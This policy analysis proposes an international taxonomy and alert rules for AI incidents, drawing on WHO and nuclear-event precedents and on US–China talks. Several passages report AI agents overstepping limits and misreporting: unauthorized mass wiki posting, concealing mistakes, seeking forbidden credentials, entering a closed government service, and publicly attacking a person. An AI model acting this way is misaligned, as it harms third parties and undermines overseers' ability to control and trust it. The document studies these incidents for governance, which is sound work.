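- Is there a significant danger that it will reach other countries?
- Is there a real chance that governments will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If officials answer yes to two or more questions, the country must notify WHO. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. If officials answer yes to fewer than two, they keep the case open and reassess it when they learn more.

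The study closest to the trial proposed here is probably *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, by Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues. Between November 2009 and January 2010, officials from 142 countries judged whether they would notify WHO of the same ten invented events. Across the events, the median share choosing the most common answer was 78%. If 78% say yes and the rest say no, two countries picked at random agree only about 66% of the time. On six events, between 76% and 91% of countries would have notified WHO, but on the other four the majority was only 54% to 60%.

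One of those four was an accident that caused blast and burn injuries. Few officials thought it could spread or disrupt trade, so the answer depended on whether it was both serious and unusual. Another was a moderate rise in dengue fever. Haustein and colleagues think full agreement on its seriousness would require a numerical threshold.

Officials in 64% of countries also broke the two-yes rule at least once. A form that calculated the result would prevent this, but it might not improve the decisions. If officials had always followed the rule, they would have reported more events that a panel of seven experts considered not notifiable, without catching significantly more of the important ones. A better form for AI auditors would calculate the result and let them override it with a written reason.

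Two officials can make the same mistake, so agreement between them does not establish accuracy. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested accuracy by having an investigator apply Annex 2 to 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged each event in hindsight. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events that proved to be of international concern, but also 80 of the 129 that did not. The investigator's answers matched the experts' on 96% of events for travel and trade and 81% for spread, but only 58% for unusualness and 50% for seriousness.

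Missing an epidemic is much worse than filing an unnecessary report, so this trade-off is reasonable as long as reports are few. It would be less reasonable for AI if automated monitoring produced thousands of candidate incidents a week. The weak result for "serious" should also concern AI regulators, because the EU and OECD definitions both depend on that word.

In a survey from the same months, 88% of officials rated their knowledge of Annex 2 as good or excellent, and 95% found it usually or always useful (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012, *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*). Asking auditors whether they understand a taxonomy is therefore no substitute for a trial. The officials did know what would help, though, with about 68% wanting more practice cases and 50% wanting thresholds for specific diseases.

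### A stress test with ten AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues asked instead whether a set of rules would catch the incidents it was meant to. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? If not, discard it. |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? If so, discard it. |
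| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a CBRN weapon, did somebody take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it at level 4 or 5? |
| 6. Spread | Would containing it take several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
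| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that other systems share? |

Each incident has one of three possible outcomes: "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help; or "discard". The outcomes for the ten incidents were as follows.

| Incident | Result | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Met the criterion for immediate escalation |
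| Users made sexualized deepfakes of people without consent | Escalate | Serious only when taken together |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | Little actual harm, but potentially severe |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | No single event to assess |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a person who had rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
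| Police stopped an alleged plot to use ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use |
| A developer allegedly failed to warn police about a violent user | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate | Crossed borders and was hard to undo |
| A network of websites fed disinformation into chatbots' training data | Escalate | Crossed borders and was hard to undo |

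The criteria worked well when an incident had a clear beginning, a severe outcome and an obvious link to AI. They worked less well for the ricin case, whose classification would change from "discard" to "escalate" if investigators later confirmed that a model had helped. Annex 2 handles such cases better because it instructs officials to reassess them. A taxonomy for AI should likewise include a "not yet known" classification with a review date.

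The deepfakes and the psychological harm exposed a gap in the severity scale. Both incidents escalated at the harm criterion, which requires level 4, but each scored 3 in several kinds of harm and 4 in none. The framework has no rule for combining those scores, so teams that followed the written rules strictly could have stopped at level 3. The result seems to depend on the researchers' judgment that the harm was severe overall. The sample five-level scale proposed earlier has the same weakness, because the highest score in any one column sets the level. Flagging any case with level 3 in two or more columns for a second look would be safer than adding up the scores, which could count one death under health, rights and community.

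### Four ways that rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues traced the difficulties to four patterns in existing rules. One is waiting for proof of harm. A developer may see that its model helped someone with a dangerous weapon, but it cannot see what that person did next. If the duty to report begins only with an injury, the report will come too late. WHO's list of diseases that must always be reported avoids this problem, and it inspired the criterion for immediate escalation.

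Assessing incidents one at a time can also hide severe harm. When deepfake production peaked, users were making about 6,700 an hour, and an assessor who scored each image separately would never have found a severe case.

Some thresholds are also hard to test. The EU AI Act counts an infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. To test for this, a developer would have to list all those duties and decide what a breach of each would look like in its data. California's numerical thresholds are easy to test but leave out moderate harm, such as a data breach that distresses 10,000 people.

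The last pattern is applying rules for events to ongoing conditions, such as psychological harm from chatbots or the slow erosion of reliable information. These harms involve no single event to report, and they are always present and always international. If their presence were enough to trigger a report, the reports would never stop, but otherwise nobody would report them.

Watching for abnormal changes, a method Gomez and colleagues borrowed from banks, would avoid this problem but takes some preparation. Developers must first agree on what to count. OpenAI has published figures on signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured conversations with a potential for "disempowerment", so nobody can add the two together. Developers must then measure continuously rather than publish occasional studies. Both steps are needed before anyone can set a tolerance, meaning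 a level or rate of change that triggers a report. If developers skip these steps, each will in effect choose its own baseline.

A tolerance also has to allow for growing use. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported incidents with self-driving cars in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But they estimated that the cars drove over three times as far in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. An official who saw only the totals would have thought the cars were becoming more dangerous. The total still matters, because the number of victims can rise even as the rate falls.

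The stress test is better at finding weak points than at measuring them. Ten incidents are a small sample, and two of them overlap because both Russian cases include the same disinformation network. The researchers who wrote the criteria also applied them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. No second team classified the incidents, so kappa cannot be calculated. Nearly all the incidents were already notorious, so the test cannot show how many trivial cases the criteria would escalate. Edelstein and colleagues could measure false alarms only because most of their 175 events had turned out not to matter internationally.

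### The wiki incident

A case from September 2026 would be a good addition to any trial. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had been dormant for years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI, whose leadership had reportedly known for weeks, admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

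OpenAI said it had treated the posts as an example of misalignment, like others it had already described, rather than as a security incident. It argued that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But a dormant wiki full of posts fits neither category well, which supports OpenAI's argument.

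*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several definitions and finds no agreement on whether potential harm is enough for an event to count as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both near misses and events that caused harm.

| Definition | Does the wiki incident count? |
|---|---|
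| EU Code | Unclear, for the reasons above |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not: nobody was hurt, and the clause on deception covers only models that deceive their developer |
| OECD | Only if unwanted posts are harm to property or a community; otherwise it could be a hazard |
| Wei and Heim | Yes, if the posts did harm or could have |
| LOC-1, as drafted earlier | Yes, if nobody had authorized the posts |

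Under LOC-1, two careful teams could still disagree about the type of record. One might write "incident" because somebody has to clean up the site, and the other "hazard" because hardly anyone used it. They might also disagree about whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Two extra rules would settle both points. The first would count any unauthorized change to somebody else's system, however small, as harm to property. The second would put events with the same cause within 12 months in one record. The wiki case would then be one incident at severity 1, with the number of posts in a separate field.

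### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its framework on 16 September, along with six more incidents in which models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not supposed to have, put files on the public internet, or communicated between training environments that should have been separate. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks.

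| Track | Public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Takes longer; generally for complex cases that involve third parties |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal duties can delay the details. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case and is overruled can take it to senior leadership. When an incident's importance is uncertain, the framework favors disclosure.

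This goes further than the EU Code in one way, since reports under the Code go to authorities, not the public. But the tracks sort cases by how much work they need, not by what happened or how bad it was, so they cannot replace a taxonomy. A case like the wiki one might well land on the slowest track because the wiki belonged to someone else. The company also still decides what to disclose. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and a reliability trial would be a good way to start. Reviewers at several companies could sort the same 50 flagged cases and see how often they chose to disclose the same ones.

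### What to do when teams disagree

The right remedy depends on why the teams disagreed, which is where their written reasons become useful. The examples in this table are constructed.

| Disagreement | Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Half the teams call unwanted posts an incident and half a hazard | The definition does not settle whether the posts are harm | Rewrite the definition |
| Teams cannot decide whether a naval blockade is a threat or a use of force | The rule is clear, but hard to apply | Add an example: announcing a blockade is a threat, and stopping ships is force |
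| Teams mix up "exceeds permission" and "exceeds task" | The two categories overlap in practice | Merge them |
| Teams accept the same facts but rate the harm differently | They value the harm differently | Record both answers |

Before changing the taxonomy, designers should check for simpler causes of disagreement, such as a badly written case file or a team without the right expertise. In a pilot for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three people classified five incidents. They disagreed most about harm, but two of them had much less background than the third. Training can help, but it probably isn't enough by itself. In the study by Haustein and colleagues, officials agreed more with the experts if they used Annex 2 more often, but frequency of use and national income together explained only 15% of the differences.

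Examples take little effort to write and can be quite specific. *HarmPot* (2024), a scheme for rating whether social media posts could lead to violence, gives typical cases for each of its four levels, such as slurs for level 1 and explicit calls to violence for level 3. The engineers who reached a kappa of 0.89 on technical causes first tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of their incidents, then refined it. They didn't report a kappa for the draft, so we can't tell how much the revision helped. Designers should report kappa both before and after revising, and test the new wording on new cases, because teams will remember how they settled the old ones.

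Merging needs more care because it raises agreement even when it makes the taxonomy worse. Suppose two teams sort 100 cases into "exceeds permission", "exceeds task" and "neither". They agree on 15, 15 and 46 cases respectively. In another 20 cases, one team chooses "exceeds permission" and the other chooses "exceeds task", and they disagree in some other way on the last 4. If each team uses each of the two "exceeds" labels 26 times, kappa is 0.62. Merging those labels raises it to 0.92. If the taxonomy had only one category, the teams would always agree, but their classifications would provide no information. Designers should therefore merge two categories only if a developer would fix both problems in the same way.

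Some disagreements will survive every revision. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that AI models gave to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists shared detailed instructions, their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are the most dangerous. Interviews suggested that the cause was different priorities rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. An average of their ratings would have represented none of these views. With only three raters, the study can't show how common such differences are, but it does show that they can persist among experts.

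When teams disagree because of their values, one is usually consistently stricter than the other, even though both accept the same facts and the wording has been made clearer. The record should then keep both answers with the reasons. For example, Model K wrongly refused an estimated 60,000 extra rental applicants a year. At $10,000 per refusal, the harm is $600 million, which is level 3. A country that valued each refusal at $20,000 would get $1.2 billion, which is level 4. The severity field could read "3 (Country A), 4 (Country B)", with the two values beside it, so that an official elsewhere can see that both countries accept the figure of 60,000 and differ only on the dollar value of each refusal.

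## Getting countries to adopt the taxonomy and keeping it current

Country A and Country B can keep two severity ratings in one record only if both agree to use the same kind of record. The officials negotiating that agreement will argue about wording, usually because something else depends on it.

### What governments bargain over

Legal duties depend on definitions. The EU Code's reporting deadline varies with the kind of incident, so classifying an AI agent's break-in under a different heading can change the deadline. Definitions also matter in trade, because World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A government could use a definition in such a standard to help justify keeping a foreign model out of its market, or another government could use it to help challenge the ban.

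Secrecy is harder to resolve through negotiation, because a government that reports that its own AI system broke into a power company also reveals what the system can do. Armed forces also want to stay free to use AI, which is why several laws exempt them.

Two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly because the technology could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. If loss of control becomes a normal reason to refuse an export, governments will also dispute its definition for commercial reasons.

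The United States and China have different stated priorities. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would compare how they review advanced models before deployment and keep people responsible for oversight. But President Trump opposes strong regulation, so the United States would probably resist categories that automatically create duties. President Xi wants AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China also objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. China might therefore accept a category for loss of control but reject a threshold that only its own models exceed.

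The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while keeping a single market, so the EU needs categories that fit duties it already enforces. India's 2025 guidelines include "Innovation over Restraint" among their principles and call for risk assessment suited to Indian conditions. A short core taxonomy with a national annex would therefore suit India better than a long binding list.

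Many lower-income countries are more concerned with getting access to AI than with its risks. The African Union's 2024 strategy, for example, emphasizes data, computing and skills as well as reducing risks. Even a basic audit of a frontier developer costs an estimated $300,000 or more, and a government that cannot pay for one gains little from a shared taxonomy unless it can read other countries' findings.

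### The US–China incident alert

On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington five days later, the two governments had agreed to create a channel for such incidents.

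The United States and China described their commitment to cooperate on AI in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the Chinese text.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
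| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The countries "established" it | The countries "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Trump uses the term to mean AI in general, while researchers usually mean AI far beyond human ability. Under the researchers' definition, the channel would not cover the false tip that Philadelphia police received from one of Anthropic's smaller models.

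Holding the AI talks alongside trade negotiations may also affect the result. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same September package covered tariffs and that the two sides were also discussing rare earths. Trade officials meet regularly, which should keep AI on the agenda. But they could also give up a clear definition in exchange for a tariff concession, or suspend the AI talks during a trade dispute.

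### What the November talks settled

The November talks between the US and China settled very little that an auditor could use. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for the next AI exchange. Public statements also didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

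Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought AI should have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These promises differ, since a ship's automatic defense against a missile would break the first but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for human control of AI but no military pledge. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how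 the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the incident channel. The leaders have another chance to settle it in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

The project is still worth pursuing. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires the two countries only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Sun thinks designated contacts, emergency procedures and protocols for classifying incidents would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. But a classification protocol can't help if the other side doesn't answer, and the record of earlier hotlines is discouraging. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy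 in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

### When an alert should be due

If the governments required alerts only for incidents at level 4 or above on the severity scale proposed earlier, they could miss some dangerous ones. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that one country might mistake a technical event for an attack. That danger has little to do with how much damage the event causes.

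A better rule might require an alert when an AI system has reached, or will probably reach, computers in the other country, and officials there could take this for an attack. The two rules give different answers in these constructed cases:

| Case | Level 4 or above? | Could the other country mistake it for an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| During training, an American model gets into a closed part of a Chinese government statistics service | No | Yes |
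| A model helps a poisoner who makes 200 people seriously ill in one American city | Yes | No |
| An agent from a Chinese company spreads through American ports and causes $2 billion in damage | Yes | Yes |
| An agent changes a payroll record at the company that runs it | No | No |

The first case resembles an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Such an incident is embarrassing between allies, but a rival government could see it as espionage.

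Nuclear law already separates the duty to warn from the rating of severity. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires countries to give warning when a release of radioactive material could cross a border and matter for another country's safety, with no minimum number of casualties.

An alert could be as short as this constructed one for the statistics service:

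| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | LOC-1, loss of control; event: unauthorized access |
| What happened | An AI agent entered a closed part of the service at 14:20 |
| Who ordered it | Nobody; the agent was in a training exercise |
| How to check this | The network addresses the agent used, with times |
| How to stop it | The developer has shut it down; block the listed addresses |
| Not yet known | Whether the agent copied data |
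| Next update | In six hours |

The field for checking matters because a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The form protects some secrets by leaving out how the agent got in. This fits a suggestion by Kyle Chan, a fellow at the think tank Brookings, that the two countries start by exchanging limited technical information.

Speed also depends on companies, and Lim and Kok note that the plan doesn't involve the private sector. If a developer keeps an incident to itself for weeks, as OpenAI reportedly did with the wiki posts, its government can't warn anyone within a day. Each government would therefore need its own rule requiring developers to report such cases to it within hours.

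### OpenAI's call for shared criteria

In September OpenAI called for shared criteria for disclosing incidents, and there is a good case for letting it help write them. Developers are usually the first to see an incident, and they know which facts they can establish from their logs. If a definition required facts beyond those, the reports would be full of guesses.

But OpenAI would have to follow the criteria it helped write. After the wiki incident, it has an interest in a standard that makes its past decisions look reasonable. It may also prefer measures that it already collects and that smaller rivals would find expensive. These preferences don't require bad faith, since people tend to find the definitions they already use the most natural.

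Regulators can test any proposal against the proposer's own record. If a company in OpenAI's position proposed reporting only incidents in which a model damaged property or stole data, regulators could apply that rule to the seven incidents OpenAI disclosed in September and count how many would have gone unreported. They should also publish each company's suggestions and let only people without a financial interest vote on the final text.

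### Three designs for adoption

Governments could adopt one binding list, agree on a short core list that each country extends with an annex, or keep their own lists and use a crosswalk to match their categories.

A binding list would make findings easiest to compare, because auditors would all use the same definitions. Its main drawback is the time it would take, since every government would have to accept every category and might have to change its laws. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, where one objection can block a decision, suggest how slow this could be. A treaty would also be hard to amend when a new kind of fault appeared. Governments in a hurry might drop the disputed categories, starting with military escalation and bias.

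Separate lists would be easy to adopt but hard to maintain. Twenty countries would have 190 pairs of lists (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and each pair would need its own crosswalk. If each country revised its list every two years, ten lists would change in a typical year. Each change would affect 19 crosswalks, for a total of about 190 updates. Mapping every list to one central list would reduce this to 20 crosswalks and about ten updates a year, but the central list would in effect be a core that nobody had formally agreed to.

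A crosswalk also can't recover information that an auditor never recorded. If Country A files every break-in under cybersecurity, the crosswalk can't show which ones an AI agent carried out against its instructions.

If the taxonomy has a short core list and national annexes, countries have to agree only on the core. They need a secretariat to maintain it, and auditors have to learn both the core and the local annex. A government could put everything inconvenient in its annex, or use the annex to narrow a core definition. Allowing annexes to add categories and fields, but not to change how core findings are classified, would prevent most of this.

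The core and annex design is the best of the three for most purposes, because it gives auditors comparable findings without requiring countries to settle every political dispute first. The core could begin with the categories that the crosswalk found in several countries' rules, building on the convergence that some observers see among the major powers. The binding part could be smaller than the core and cover only cross-border alerts.

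### Translation

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers). It appears in the title of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and in the name of TC260 itself, a cybersecurity standards committee. When the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, English speakers saw a change of policy, but the two names could be identical in a literal Chinese translation.

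German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also mean both safety and security. French has two words, but their meanings vary by field. In aviation, *sécurité* means preventing accidents and *sûreté* means preventing attacks, but nuclear engineers use *sûreté* for preventing accidents.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". A careless Chinese translation of the instruction "report safety incidents but not security incidents" would use *anquan* for both, but a translator would notice the contradiction. The heading "AI safety incident" would be more dangerous, because a Chinese auditor could reasonably file a hacker's attack under it and nobody would see a mistake.

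The simplest remedy is to keep the words "safety" and "security" out of the taxonomy's core. The core can instead classify harms by whether a person intended them, a distinction translators can easily express in any language. Where auditors need a Chinese term for security, AI experts could follow Chinese nuclear experts, who already use *anbao* for security and keep *anquan* for safety.

Each language version should also have its own examples, written by native speakers. If translators only convert the English examples, the Chinese text will contain the same hidden assumptions. Designers can then give both sets of examples to auditors working in each language. If the two groups classify the examples the same way, the definitions probably match.

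A reliability trial can measure the remaining differences between the English and Chinese versions. For example, suppose that pairs of English-reading teams and pairs of Chinese-reading teams each reached a kappa of 0.75, but mixed pairs reached only 0.50. The two versions would probably differ in meaning, since each is clear to its own readers. If all three figures were 0.50, the definition would be vague in both languages, and a better translation would not help.

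Governments must also decide which language version prevails in a dispute. An English master text would be quicker to maintain, but China might refuse it. Treaties usually give several languages equal authority. Equal authority is practical for a core of six categories if no change takes effect until experts have approved it in every official language.

### Possible hosts

Somebody has to maintain the text, organize votes and publish changes. Four existing bodies could do at least part of this work: ISO, which writes international standards; the OECD; the network of government institutes that ran the three joint tests; and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

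| Host | Members | Speed | Technical skill | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | National standards bodies of more than 160 countries, including the United States, China and India | Often about three years for a standard | Strong on drafting; many experts work for companies | Charges for most standards |
| OECD | 38 countries, mostly wealthy democracies | Over 18 months for its incident definitions | Strong on definitions and statistics; does not test models | China and India are not members |
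| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya | Months for a joint test | The strongest on testing models | China is not a founding member, and the network cannot bind anyone |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts who serve as individuals | Yearly reports | Broad; assesses research and does not write standards | Does not cover military AI |

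ISO is the strongest candidate for the core because American and Chinese bodies already work together there. Its experts often come from the companies that would have to follow the standard, so ISO would need the voting rule suggested above. Poorer countries may also struggle to send people to years of meetings.

The network should draft and test the definitions, if it can include Chinese laboratories. The OECD could keep its incident terms aligned with the taxonomy's core. The UN panel has the widest political backing, but the United States is unlikely to accept a large role for it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejects centralized international control of AI. The panel could still report each year on which risks the taxonomy misses.

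ISO usually revises standards too slowly for urgent changes, but for some lists, such as its country codes, a small maintenance agency makes changes without reopening the whole standard. South Sudan, for example, became independent in July 2011 and had a code within weeks. An AI taxonomy could work the same way, with slow votes on the rules and quick decisions on individual categories.

### Lessons from the nuclear event scale

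The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) is the closest precedent for a shared severity scale. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990, four years after Chernobyl, to help the public quickly grasp how serious an event was. It first applied to nuclear power plants and now also covers transport and radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals.

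| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public receives more than the yearly dose limit |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Davis-Besse, United States, 2002 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
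| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

Events with no safety significance are at level 0, and each step up is roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. The last criterion allows them to rate near misses such as the one at Davis-Besse, where nobody was hurt but corrosion had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving little to prevent an accident.

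A near miss can't be rated above level 3 on INES, but a hazard such as the pathogen finding can reach level 5 on the AI scale proposed earlier, the same level as an outbreak that killed 6,000 people. An auditor needs that worst-case rating before release, but a newspaper reader could easily misunderstand it. Public statistics should count hazards and incidents separately and never add them together.

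The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is lightly governed. More than 70 countries take part, each with a national officer. The country where an event happens assigns the rating, and the international agencies behind the scale provide the manual and pass on the information. Governments probably found this arrangement easier to accept than foreign inspectors, but it lets a country rate its own events. In March 2011 Japan first put Fukushima at level 4, while France's nuclear regulator said publicly that it looked like a 6. Japan raised the rating to 5 after a week, and to 7 a month after the accident began. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since nobody could measure the releases properly at first. An AI record should mark early ratings as provisional and give the date of the next review.

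Critics also object that the top level has no upper limit. Chernobyl and Fukushima share level 7, although by common estimates Fukushima released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed an alternative scale that would calculate an accident's magnitude, as seismologists do for earthquakes. The AI scale's level 5 has the same problem, and including a rough estimate of deaths in each level 5 record only partly fixes it.

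The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) excludes deliberate attacks. An AI scale can't do that, because it has to cover biological misuse, which is deliberate by definition. Loss of control is also harder to measure than radiation, because it has no agreed unit.

The most transferable lesson from INES is how it was set up. It was voluntary, had a narrow purpose, and covered one kind of facility before expanding. An AI scale could start with unreleased general-purpose models and add deployed systems once the first version has been shown to work.

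### Versions, identifiers and old findings

Models change faster than reactors, so the taxonomy needs rules for changing without making old records unreadable.

An identifier should never get a second meaning, as the renumbered weapons subdomain in the MIT Repository showed. If designers withdraw LOC-1, its code should stay in the register and point to its replacement, as retired codes do in the Eticas taxonomy.

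Version numbers can show how much a change affects comparisons. These rules are a constructed example:

| Change | New version | What happens to old findings |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording; the same cases fit | 1.0 to 1.0.1 | Nothing |
| A definition moves, so some cases change category | 1.0 to 1.1 | Auditors recode a random sample |
| Designers split, merge or withdraw a category | 1.0 to 2.0 | Auditors recode everything at level 4 or above, and a sample of the rest |
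| Urgent addition | A provisional code, such as P-01 | Auditors add the code to recent findings that fit |

Reviewing the taxonomy every two years would be reasonable, or sooner if more than a tenth of findings are classified as "other". Each category should also have its own review date. If nobody reviews a category by then, the register marks it "overdue" but keeps it, because deleting it automatically would lose findings.

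The World Health Organization reserves codes in its classification of diseases for new illnesses, so in early 2020 it could assign one to COVID-19 without waiting for a revision. An AI taxonomy could handle urgent additions similarly, by letting any three members open a provisional code within a week. The code would expire after 12 months unless the members voted to keep it, which would stop a passing scare from becoming a permanent category.

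Recoding earlier findings when the taxonomy changes prevents false trends. Suppose auditors file 120 findings under LOC-1, the code for loss of control, in 2027. The next version moves blocked attempts to a new code, and in 2028 auditors file 90 findings under LOC-1. Without recoding, findings appear to have fallen by 25%. Recoding the 2027 findings moves 40 blocked attempts to the new code and leaves 80 under LOC-1, so loss-of-control findings rose by 12.5% on a comparable basis.

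Revising a classification can change the recorded numbers even when the underlying events are the same. When the United States adopted a new edition of the disease classification in 1999, its statisticians had coded a set of earlier deaths under both editions. The new rules assigned about 30% fewer of those deaths to influenza and pneumonia. Without that comparison, the drop could have been mistaken for a real decline in deaths from these illnesses.

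Auditors should add the new code to an old finding and keep the original. A company may have fixed a fault or a regulator may have issued a fine because of the old code, and readers need to see what the auditor wrote at the time. Some old findings will lack the detail needed to recode them. Auditors should mark these "cannot recode", because a guess would make the trend look more certain than it is.

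### How adoption can fail

Governments can reach agreement most quickly by choosing words that each can interpret differently. Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the May 2026 summit produced "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments had endorsed "strategic stability", but their accounts showed that they meant different things by it. Governments could easily interpret "minimum guardrails" and "major military actions" differently too.

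If a definition is ambiguous, each country would record different kinds of cases under the same name. Ambiguity does more harm there than in diplomacy, where it can be useful because it keeps people talking. Other governments might also copy the wording. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told reporters in September that an AI notification mechanism would set a precedent others may follow.

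Before signing, negotiators can check whether both sides interpret the agreed wording the same way. They could give ten case files to experts from each side and ask which cases would require an alert. If the American experts chose six cases and the Chinese experts chose a different six, the two sides would still disagree about when the wording requires an alert.

A taxonomy can also fail after countries adopt it, because careful reporting can make a country look unsafe. Suppose one country audits 20 models and files 60 findings, while another audits two and files three. The first has three findings per model and the second has 1.5, but the gap could come from better auditors as easily as from worse models. If ministers in the first country face a scandal over the 60 findings, they will learn to audit less. It would help to publish the number of audits and their assurance levels beside the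 findings, and to run a few of the same tests in both countries. The shared test results could show whether a country with few findings had safe models or had not looked for problems.
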